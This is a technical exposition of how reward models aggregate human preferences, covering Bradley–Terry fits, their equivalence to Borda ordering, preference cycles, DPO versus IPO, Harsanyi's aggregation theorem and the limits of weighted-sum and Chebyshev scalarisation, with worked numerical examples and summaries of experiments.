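No set of utilities can produce these shares, so more rounds of fitting would not help. Under the model, the odds must multiply. If *a* beats *b* at odds of 3 to 2 and *b* beats *c* at odds of 2 to 1, then *a* must beat *c* at odds of 3 to 1. Here A beats B at 3 to 2 and B always beats C, so A should always beat C, yet it loses two times in five. The majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so a transitive majority order does not guarantee a good fit.

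### Noise or disagreement

A gap of 18 points could be luck with only five voters. If 500 voters split in the same proportions, chance would typically move each share by about 2 points, so something else would have to explain the gap.

If the split comes from errors about one shared utility, B is slightly better than A, but if the voters want different things, 0.31 is not the value of B to any of them. A 60 per cent preference for one option could come from 100 people who each choose it six times out of ten, or from 60 who always choose it and 40 who never do. Asking the same people again would help distinguish these cases, because random errors should make individuals change their answers, while stable disagreement should not. Datasets with one label per comparison do not contain this information.

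Both readings can be partly true. In the model that Dong and colleagues study, each annotator has personal utilities and also makes random errors. When such annotators' choices are pooled, the fitted utility gap is neither a vote count nor an average of their utility gaps. Suppose one annotator values *a* 6 units above *b*, while two others value *b* 2 units above *a*. The average gap is 0.67 in favour of *a*. But the three annotators choose *a* 99.8, 12 and 12 per cent of the time, which averages 41 per cent, and a Bradley–Terry fit to that share gives a gap of 0.36 in favour of *b*. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a very strong preference affects the average share little more than a fairly strong one. If the two opposing preferences were mild enough, the one strong preference would outweigh them.

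### Does the fitted number measure quality?

The case for reading a fitted utility as a measure of how good a response is depends on four premises:

1. Each response has one utility, which is the same for all voters.
2. Choices depend on the utility gap plus an error with a logistic distribution.
3. Errors in different comparisons are independent.
4. Voters are less decisive the closer two responses are in value.

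Sun and colleagues make similar assumptions about annotators. They assume that each response has a fixed true utility and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it. The annotator always chooses the response that looks better to them, so all the randomness comes from which annotator the developer asks.

Cycles are the clearest evidence against a single utility. In the earlier three-voter cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three. If each option had a single utility, the utility gaps around any cycle would add up to zero, because each utility would be added once and subtracted once. Under Bradley–Terry, a two-thirds share requires a gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps here add up to 2.08. Dong and colleagues use this sum as a test, and prove that the further it is from zero, the worse the best possible reward must fit. In this example, the best-fitting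 reward gives all three options the same utility and predicts a 50 per cent share for every pair.

The result would be the same if the options were rock, paper and scissors, each of which always beats one of the others. Equal rewards here do not mean voters are indifferent. If C became unavailable, a clear majority would still prefer A to B, but the policy would earn the same reward for choosing either.

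**Logistic errors.** This premise affects the distances between options more than their order. Hamilton and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone fits are usually very similar. For the five voters, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats B 41 per cent of the time, B beats C 83 per cent and C beats A 23 per cent, each within about one percentage point of the Bradley–Terry prediction. The models diverge when one option nearly always wins. In Bradley–Terry, a 99.9 per cent win rate implies a utility gap 6.3 times as large as a 75 per cent win rate does, compared with 4.6 times in Thurstone's model. Developers rarely have the thousands of comparisons of a very lopsided pair needed to distinguish the models, so the size of a large reward gap depends partly on which one they assume.

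The Bradley–Terry fit assumes that errors are independent. If most annotators favor long answers, their errors do not cancel out, and the fit counts length as part of the utility. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only makes this wrong estimate more precise. Errors can also be linked within one person's answers. Ranking A above B and B above C already implies A above C, but the pairwise fit counts this as a third piece of evidence. The Plackett–Luce model instead treats the ranking as two successive choices. Fitted to the same five rankings, it gives B a utility of 0.49 and C a utility of −0.80, compared with 0.31 and −1.24 for the pairwise fit. The order is the same, but the gap between A and C shrinks by more than a third. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert rankings into pairs, so this difference arises in practice.

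**Indecision as closeness.** Sun and colleagues defend a version of this premise with findings from psychology that people find it harder to tell two things apart when their values are similar. That is plausible on average, but the model requires the same relation between value and indecision for every pair, and how decisive people are also depends on how easy the difference is to see. Suppose two copies of an essay differ only by a typing error in the last line. Nearly everyone who notices the error will choose the clean copy, and a 99 per cent share implies a gap of 4.6, although the essays are almost equally good. If one of two pieces of medical advice contains a dangerous mistake that annotators lack the training to spot, they may split evenly, which implies a gap of zero.

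The model can still be useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading it as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems about right. The fit is most credible when the judges want similar things, the differences between options are about equally easy to see, and few options win nearly all their comparisons. A developer can check some of this by comparing predicted and actual win rates for pairs with many labels. The check can expose a preference cycle or a poorly fitting curve, but not a bias that all the annotators share, because the model can fit biased choices perfectly.

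### Whether reward models need Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues partly defend current practice. If the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold and the true utility varies smoothly with the features of the text, a suitable neural network recovers the utility gaps as the data grow, even though each response appears only once. The guarantee is weaker for pairs with very unequal utilities, where a small error in the estimated probability produces a large error in the estimated gap.

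They then argue that the Bradley–Terry model is unnecessary. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses needs to rank them correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true utility does that. Instead, they ignore the pairing, label every winning response 1 and every losing response 0, and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's score, which they use as the reward, estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent rather than a particular one.

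Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness and responses from six versions of the Gemma and Llama models. Existing reward models served as annotators, with between 5 and 38 per cent of their labels wrong. The researchers then used each newly trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and Bradley–Terry outperformed them only when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

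The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the argument. The simulated annotators shared one utility and made logistic errors, so the Bradley–Terry assumptions were true by design. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from handling limited, noisy data better, and the experiments don't test how the methods compare when annotators really disagree. Picking the best of 500 also depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning uses the distances between them as well. There is no more reason to trust those distances in a classifier's scores than in Bradley–Terry utilities.

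The same study questions the practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt, because these are often too similar to judge reliably. Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators pick the better response only 67 per cent of the time if the responses' true utilities vary by about as much as the noise. In their experiments, comparing responses to different prompts gave better rewards, especially when responses to the same prompt were much alike. In principle, it also determines the constant that same-prompt comparisons leave open. However, the experiments used simulated annotators that already had a score for every response, and a person may have no such scale for judging whether a sonnet is better than a tax calculation.

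Bradley–Terry remains the usual starting point, and the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book still opens its chapter on reward models with it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a broader probabilistic reward model. Changing the error distribution or switching to a classifier can improve the estimates, but a single number per response still cannot represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

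## Why Bradley–Terry fits rank options by Borda score

The Bradley–Terry fit to the five voters ranked the responses B, A, C, which is also their Borda order. The two orders always match when the data cover every pair of options and each option has its own freely adjustable utility, whether or not the voters behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In this idealised setting, a developer who fits one reward to the comparisons of people who disagree gets the same ranking as a Borda count would give.

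### The theorem and its proof

Take one prompt and a fixed comparison set, and let *D*(*a*) be the frequency of response *a* in it. Suppose that each comparison draws both its responses independently from *D*, and that there are enough data to know every preference share exactly. Maximum likelihood then picks the utilities that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(u) \;=\; -\sum_{a,b} D(a)\,D(b)\,P(a \text{ over } b)\,\log \sigma(u_a-u_b).$$

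The theorem is that, if this loss has a finite minimum, *u_a* is greater than *u_b* exactly when *a* has a higher Borda score than *b*. The Borda score here uses rivals drawn from *D*, and a response drawn against itself counts as a tie.

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give takes two steps. At the minimum, no small change in a utility can reduce the loss. Raising *u_a* slightly changes the loss on the pair *a*, *b* at a rate proportional to σ(*u_a* − *u_b*) − P(*a* over *b*), the predicted share minus the actual one. Over all rivals, these differences must add up to zero, so

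$$\sum_b D(b)\,\sigma(u_a-u_b) \;=\; \sum_b D(b)\,P(a \text{ over } b).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of *a*, and the left-hand side is the Borda score the model predicts for it. The fit to the five voters matched predicted wins to actual wins in the same way.

The second step uses the fact that the left-hand side is the same function for every option. Define

$$f(t) \;=\; \sum_b D(b)\,\sigma(t-u_b),$$

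the predicted score of an option with utility *t*. Every term increases with *t*, so *f* does too. Since the Borda score of each option equals *f* of its utility, a higher score always goes with a higher utility, and equal scores go with equal utilities.

For the five voters, the fitted utilities were 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, and *f* turns them into 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30. These equal the actual Borda scores if each response gets half a win against itself. A beats B by three votes to two, but a fit that put A above B would predict more total wins for A than for B, and A has fewer.

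An and colleagues point out that minimizing the same loss on a single pair ranks the majority's choice first. Fitted to A and B alone, the model puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Adding the comparisons with C puts B ahead by 0.31 instead.

The first step depends on the logistic curve. In Thurstone's model, the corresponding condition gives different pairs different weights, so predicted and actual totals need not match and this proof fails. The theorem also needs a finite fit, which does not exist if some option never loses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles this case by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared utilities. When all pairs are equally common, the penalty only adds a term to the left-hand side that also increases with *u_a*, so the order is still Borda's. Uneven sampling of pairs and reward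 models that cannot give each response its own utility break the theorem's assumptions.

### From chess to language models

Zermelo had already equated predicted and actual wins in 1929. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry later rediscovered the equation, as did Ford, and Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that the preference shares came from a Bradley–Terry model. The Borda order is unsurprising under that assumption, because in any pair the option with the higher utility also wins the majority contest and has the higher average share.

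The result is more informative when the assumption fails. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) stated the result in nearly the form given here in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) explored similar links in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, which studies when ranking algorithms converge to an optimal order.

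Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to language models and interpreted it more broadly. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator was applying or a momentary lapse. The fit averages over all of these in the same way, so the theorem applies to differences between criteria as well as differences between people.

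### Majority labels give Copeland's order

The theorem applies to whatever preference shares the model is fitted to, so a developer who alters the shares before fitting changes the voting rule. If the developer replaces split votes with the majority's choice, every share above a half becomes 1 and every share below a half becomes 0. Each option's Borda score then equals its Copeland score, the fraction of majority contests it wins.

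This step changes the voting rule, although it looks like removing noise from the labels. For the five voters, it changes the fitted order from B, A, C to A, B, C. The fit also needs a penalty on large utilities, because A never loses in the altered data.

An and colleagues try to obtain Copeland's order from the raw labels instead, using a loss that flattens out once one response is clearly ahead. They prove that the fit for any single pair follows the majority. But the logistic loss also follows the majority on a single pair, yet produces Borda's order when there are more than two options, so the proof does not show which order the new loss produces. They do report synthetic experiments in which different losses recovered different voting rules.

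Some voting rules cannot be computed from pairwise preference shares alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that award points by position, only Borda can be. Suppose half the voters rank three options B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair is evenly split, and A has no first places. If the two halves instead rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair is still evenly split, but B has no first places. Plurality voting gives different results for these two electorates, so it cannot be computed from the pairwise shares, which are identical.

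### Whether the fit recovers average utility

A common alternative to a Borda election is to prefer the response with the highest average utility, so that a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. Bradley–Terry utilities are cardinal, and the model links strength of preference to choice, so they might provide this, but whether they do can depend on how noisy the voters are.

Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, and each voter's choices follow the logistic curve. In both cases below, B's supporters care ten times as much as A's.

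| | Gap for A's supporters | Gap for B's supporters | Average gap | Share choosing A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | 1 | 10 | 3.4 in favour of B | 44% | 0.25 in favour of B |
| **Case 2** | 4 | 40 | 13.6 in favour of B | 59% | 0.36 in favour of A |

In the first case, A's supporters prefer it so weakly that they choose B 27 per cent of the time, while B's supporters almost never choose A. A therefore loses its majority, and the fit ranks B higher, as average utility does. In the second case, A's supporters choose A 98 per cent of the time, so nearly all of the 60 per cent show up in the data. B's supporters care even more than before, but this barely changes the data, because strength of preference affects only how often people choose the option they like less, and B's supporters already almost never did.

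Utility is measured in units set by the size of the errors, so the second case could be the same people as the first, making errors a quarter as large. With these proportions, A takes the lead once its supporters pick it more than five times in six. More accurate annotation can therefore move the reward away from average utility.

Fitting the same data differently would not solve this. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.36 also chooses A 59 per cent of the time, but in that population A has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general point with voters who make no errors. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half the voters and −1 to the rest, its average is 1. If B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so an algorithm that uses only the comparisons must rank the two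 options the same way in both, and will be wrong for at least one. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises whenever the probability of a choice is not a linear function of the difference in utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which the Borda order matches the order by average utility. A random voter's utility for an option deviates from that option's average by some amount. These deviations must be independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. The difference between two options' deviations must also have some probability of falling in any interval around zero, however small. Normal and uniform deviations both meet this last condition.

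This means that all options must be equally divisive, and that whether someone likes one option must not predict whether they like another. For two options, it makes the utility gaps symmetric around their average, which rules out a case where 60% of people prefer one option by 1 and 40% prefer the other by 10. Both requirements look doubtful for chatbot answers to contested questions. Two answers with the same political slant will tend to please the same people, and a blunt answer may divide opinion more than a cautious one. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the orders may still agree when the conditions don't hold.

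It might seem enough for the majority to side with average utility on every pair, but another of their examples shows otherwise:

| Share of voters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the vote, and B beats C with 90 per cent, so the majority votes rank the options in the same order as the averages. But B wins 65 per cent of its comparisons overall, compared with 60 per cent for A, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first.

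Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda score is the average of its percentile within each voter's own utilities, at least when rivals are equally common. Average utility uses the utilities themselves instead of percentiles. Percentiles compress the extremes, so a voter's favorite option comes out near the top whether the voter values it enormously or only slightly more than the others.

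They illustrate the problem with an invented college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students, but a minority need that information to work out how to pay for college. Including it gives higher average utility, while leaving it out gets a higher Borda count. They add that giving the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous, so the compression sometimes protects against that risk.

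Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much average utility this can lose. They scale every voter's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and assume a voter chooses *a* over *b* with probability σ(η(*u_a* − *u_b*)), so a larger η means more decisive choices. With at least three options and a large η, the best response can have about η times the average utility of the Borda winner. The ratio never exceeds a constant times η². Every rule that gets only one comparison from each annotator loses a factor of about η/2 in some case. Asking each annotator for more comparisons can help, since in some models two per person are enough to identify the mix of voter types under mild conditions. Developers would then have to record who made each comparison and ask the same people again.

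### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Human raters had chosen either the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies. The input to a reward model trained on the combined labels does not include which criterion the rater used.

In the original data, however, the models could often learn which criterion to apply from the kind of prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half tried to provoke bad behaviour and most in the other half were ordinary requests. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons under the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters 63 per cent of the time when it judged by the same criterion.

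The experiment used three reward models trained from Llama-2-7B, a small open language model. Two were each trained on one kind of label, and the third on the mixture. One test used 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A separate test measured how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which of two replies to an ordinary request was more helpful.

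| Training labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model kept most of the ability to recognise helpful replies, but it scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the pairs. Nobody explicitly chose this compromise, and it is a bad one for a developer who thinks safety should override helpfulness on such prompts.

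The researchers also trained models that output a distribution of utilities for each reply instead of one number. A reply that is very helpful and very harmful should get a wide distribution. Ranking replies by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1 per cent of the distribution, reduced the rate of preferring harmful replies to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions. Agreement on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent. This method can be used without knowing which criterion produced which label.

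The experiment is good evidence that pooling two criteria can produce a reward that serves neither well. It is weaker evidence for the Borda theorem, because almost any way of averaging the criteria would produce a reward somewhere between them. The relabelling also made the conflict harder to detect than it was in the original data.

The same study also addresses the theorem more directly with a synthetic test, in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Each option *a* below 0.8 had utility *a* for every voter, while each option *a* from 0.8 upwards had utility 2*a* for half the voters and 0 for the rest. The options from 0.8 upwards had the highest average utility, but their Borda scores only matched those of options between about 0.35 and 0.45. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda scores.

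### The same order with different rewards

The theorem settles the order of the fitted utilities and leaves their spacing open. A reward based on Borda scores and one based on Bradley–Terry utilities agree about which response is better, but they can disagree about how much better it is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put both rewards into one objective. In the notation used here, it is

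$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; b\sim D}\big[\Psi\big(P(a \text{ over } b)\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. The policy writes response *a*, a rival *b* comes from the comparison set, and Ψ converts the preference share into a reward. The second term is the usual drift penalty.

If Ψ is the identity function, which leaves the share unchanged, the reward is the average win rate, which is the Borda score. If Ψ(*q*) is the log-odds, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the converted share is *u_a* − *u_b*. Averaging over rivals gives *u_a* minus a constant, so training is the same as with the Bradley–Terry reward. When the model does not hold, averaging log-odds differs from fitting utilities. In the five-voter example, B's average log-odds are infinite because B always beats C, but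 its fitted utility is finite.

The earlier formula for the best policy, with its factor of exp(reward/β), also holds for the win rate, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows. If the three responses are equally likely under the reference model, the five voters' fitted utilities and win rates lead to these policies:

| Reward | β | B | A | C |
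|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry utility | 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Win rate | 1 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| Bradley–Terry utility | 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Win rate | 0.1 | 65% | 33% | 2% |

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of five ballots, with colours as the options, to criticise RLHF for passing over the majority's favourite. The paper assumes that the trained model almost always gives the answer with the highest win rate. In the table, this happens only when β is small. When β is larger, the majority's favourite still appears often, partly because the reference model already produced it.

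For these five voters, the two rewards differ mostly in scale. The gap between A and C is about four times the gap between B and A under both, so a developer could get nearly the same policy from either by adjusting β. The spacing differs more when some shares are close to 0 or 1. Raising a share from 50 to 73 per cent increases the log-odds by about 1, and so does raising it from 95 to 98 per cent, but the first step increases the win rate by about eight times as much as the second.

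In the extreme case, everyone prefers response A to response B. Suppose these are the only two responses, equally likely under the reference model and equally common as rivals. The log-odds are infinite, so the best policy never produces B, however large the drift penalty's weight β is. With the win rate, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.25, counting a response's tie with itself as half a win. This gap of 0.5 means the best policy produces A about 148 times as often as B when β is 0.1, as in the earlier example. The penalty still limits the policy because win rates cannot differ by more than 1. The odds of one response over another can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β), though this can be large (about 22,000 when β is 0.1).

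Small samples are often unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. If 80 per cent of voters prefer A, three comparisons will all favour A about half the time. Most pairs in a language-model dataset get only one comparison, which is always unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this matters most for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In theory, DPO has the same solution as fitting a Bradley–Terry reward and then training against it. In practice, developers regularise a separate reward model, so it rarely reaches the enormous reward gaps needed to fit unanimous data. This accidental underfitting keeps the policy closer to the reference model, a protection that DPO lacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise attributes DPO's tendency to over-optimise to an implicit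 reward with no upper limit, which can overwhelm the drift penalty.

Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), trains directly on comparisons but uses the win rate. For each comparison, with *w* as the chosen response and *l* as the rejected one, the loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}{\pi(l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

The logarithm measures how far training has moved the odds towards the chosen response. DPO's loss keeps falling as the logarithm grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when the logarithm equals 1/(2β) and rises beyond that. When β is 0.1, this minimum is at 5, which corresponds to the factor of 148 in the two-response example. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that IPO did better than DPO in simple bandit problems, where a policy chooses among fixed options. Those tests confirm the mechanism but don't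 show how much it matters for a language model.

Which reward makes more sense depends on why the shares differ. If voters share one utility and make logistic errors, a response that wins 99.9 per cent of its comparisons with a given rival is much better than one that wins 95 per cent, and the log-odds measure by how much. If the shares reflect stable disagreement, the two responses differ by the votes of about five people in a hundred. The win rate gives those five the same weight as any other five, while the log-odds give them more weight than the 23 who would move a vote from 50 to 73 per cent.

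## Weighted sums of scores

The Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model need only rankings or choices. Linear scalarisation needs scores. If option *a* scores *s_k*(*a*) on criterion *k*, its reward is

$$R(a) \;=\; \sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(a),$$

where each weight *w_k* is a fixed number, normally zero or above.

Weights set the exchange rate between criteria. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1, losing one point of accuracy lowers the total as much as losing three points of brevity. The rate is the same whether the answer is nearly perfect or mostly wrong. It also depends on the units, so if a developer starts marking accuracy out of 100 instead of 10 and leaves its weight alone, accuracy counts ten times as much. Doubling every criterion's weight leaves the order of the options unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as halving the drift penalty's weight β.

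When all the weights are positive, the option with the highest sum is Pareto optimal, because any option at least as good on every criterion and better on one would have a higher sum. Adding or removing other options can't change the order of two options, since each sum uses only the option's own scores. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to rules that use only rankings.

### Harsanyi's theorem

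It isn't obvious why a reward should add the scores instead of, say, multiplying them or taking the lowest. The main argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns an impartial observer who compares lotteries over outcomes that affect several people. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state its premises roughly as follows:

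- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The observer's preferences between lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
- The observer respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q*, and nobody prefers *q*, the observer prefers *p*.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms require a complete and consistent ranking of all lotteries. They also require independence and continuity, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains in plain words. *Independence* means that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two prospects doesn't change which of them is better. *Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse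 than B. Anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function.

The theorem concludes that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

$$W(p) \;=\; a_1U_1(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b,$$

with positive weights *a_i* and a constant *b* that doesn't affect the ranking.

In outline, the proof starts with two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer must be too. The observer's utility can therefore depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is the observer's. Other odds give the corresponding weighted average, and the only functions that always behave this way are weighted sums plus a constant. The indifference condition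 alone allows weights of any sign, as Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) note in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. The weights must be positive because the observer must also prefer whatever benefits someone and harms nobody.

If criteria replace people, reinforcement learning automatically satisfies the premise about the observer, because it ranks policies by their expected reward. The argument for a weighted sum then depends on the other two premises, that each score measures how good a response is by its criterion, including when chance is involved, and that two policies with the same average score on every criterion are equally good.

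### Objections to the premises

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the observer follows expected utility theory. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally ill and there is only one dose of the medicine they both need. If the observer is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. This objection matters less for criteria such as accuracy and brevity, because a criterion can't be treated unfairly.

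The unanimity premise has a similar problem. Suppose one policy gives Ann and Ben a utility of 1 each, while another uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets 2 and which gets 0. Both people are indifferent between the policies, so the observer must be too. But the coin toss always ends in inequality. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who value equality for its own sake therefore have a principled reason to reject the premise.

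Unanimity is also less convincing when people have different beliefs. Two friends may both want to bet their savings against each other because each feels sure of winning. The unanimity premise then requires the observer to approve, although at least one friend is wrong. More generally, Mongin and Pivato report that when two people differ both in what they want and in the probabilities they assign, no observer can satisfy all the premises if the two agree about even one choice.

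The theorem is an argument for fixed exchange rates between utilities, but its premises, even if accepted, don't determine the weights. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves their preferences unchanged but divides their weight by ten. Harsanyi suggested choosing the utility scales so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this.

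Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a further objection about what the utilities measure. Someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing has a utility function in which the first $500 adds more than the second. This could mean that the second $500 would do less for the person's well-being, or only that the person dislikes risk. If it is only dislike of risk, the observer is adding up something other than well-being. Greaves replies that the dispute is about the meaning of a word, because "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one.

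This dispute matters in practice when the scores are for criteria such as accuracy. If half the claims in an answer are true, its accuracy score may be 0.5, but the answer may be worth much less than a 50% chance of a completely accurate one. In that case, the theorem would support adding transformed scores instead of the raw ones.

The axioms also assume that everyone can compare every pair of lotteries. Danan and colleagues drop this assumption. They get a set of weighted sums instead of one, and one lottery counts as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every sum in the set.

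### Which options a weighted sum can select

Suppose three answers are scored for accuracy and brevity. A = (1, 0) is completely accurate but far too long, B = (0, 1) is short but wrong, and C = (0.4, 0.4) is mediocre on both. All three are Pareto optimal. If accuracy has weight *w* and brevity has weight 1 − *w*, A scores *w*, B scores 1 − *w* and C scores 0.4. For any *w*, either A or B scores at least 0.5, so C never has the highest score.

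A graph with accuracy on one axis and brevity on the other shows why. Options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Sliding this line outwards raises the sum, so the last option it touches wins. C lies inside the line from A to B, so A or B always has a higher sum. If C scored 0.6 on both criteria, it would lie outside the line and win whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, some set of non-negative weights selects an option exactly when no random mixture of options has a higher average score on every criterion.

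This can make weights hard to tune. B wins when *w* is 0.49 and A wins when it is 0.51, so a developer looking for a compromise will not find one by trying values in between. The drift penalty makes this jump smaller but does not remove it. When *w* is 0.5, β is 0.1 and the three answers are equally likely under the reference model, the best policy produces A and B each 42 per cent of the time and C only 16 per cent.

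A defender of weighted sums can reply that C is not worth having, because tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of 0.5 on both criteria, which beats C's 0.4. This is convincing when only the totals matter. For example, a delivery company that cares about its yearly fuel bill and its average delivery time loses nothing by sending some vans on fast routes and others on cheap ones.

But a person who asks a chatbot one question gets one answer, which will be either far too long or wrong, and never one that scores (0.5, 0.5). Suppose an answer is only as good as its weaker score. If we apply this standard to the averages, the coin toss gets 0.5 and C gets 0.4. If we apply it to each answer separately, the coin toss gets 0, because A and B each score 0 on one criterion, while C still gets 0.4.

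The same example tests Harsanyi's unanimity premise. If each criterion ranks lotteries by average score, the premise implies that a coin toss between A and B is exactly as good as an answer certain to score 0.5 on both criteria. Anyone who prefers the certain answer has to reject the premise or the way the scores are measured.

### When the achievable set is convex

Reinforcement learning problems often involve many steps and are usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward at each step. With several criteria, the agent receives one reward per criterion at each step. A policy's *return* on a criterion is the expected sum of that criterion's rewards, usually with later ones discounted.

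An agent that picks between two policies at random at the start can achieve any point on the line between their returns, depending on the probabilities it uses. The set of achievable returns is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points. In a process with finitely many states and actions and discounted returns, policies that randomise separately in each state achieve the same set. The frontier of a convex set never curves inward, so every Pareto-optimal return maximises some weighted sum.

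Even so, an algorithm may not find every such return. Where the frontier is straight, all the points along it tie under the same weights, and an algorithm that returns a single deterministic policy will find only a corner. In the three-answer example, the frontier is the line from A to B. A developer who wants an even split between them has to specify that mixture.

If the agent has to use deterministic policies or can't represent the mixtures, the achievable set may not be convex, and a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal policies. One reason to insist on deterministic policies, given in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), is that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. That could be hard to explain to doctors if the decision is how to treat a patient. Language models already sample their answers at random, so this restriction seldom applies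 to them. For a chatbot, the stronger objection to weighted sums is that average scores are the wrong thing to measure.

### Linear and Chebyshev scalarisation compared

*Chebyshev scalarisation* is a common alternative that penalises an option for its worst shortfall. The developer picks an ideal point *z*, slightly better than the best known score on each criterion, and chooses the option that minimises

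$$\max_k\; w_k\,\lvert s_k(a) - z_k\rvert.$$

With an ideal point of about (1, 1) and equal weights of 0.5, A and B each have a shortfall of 0.5 and C has a shortfall of 0.3, so C wins. C also wins with any other weight on accuracy between 0.375 and 0.625.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared the two rules on small simulated problems. They used each rule to guide Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future return of each action in each state. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine collects one treasure and receives a penalty for every step, and more distant treasures are worth more. The problem has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and their frontier curves inwards. Shah and Jeewa trained Q-learning with each rule and 11 pairs of weights, and averaged the results over ten trials. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and keeps track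 of many solutions at once.

| | Optimal solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
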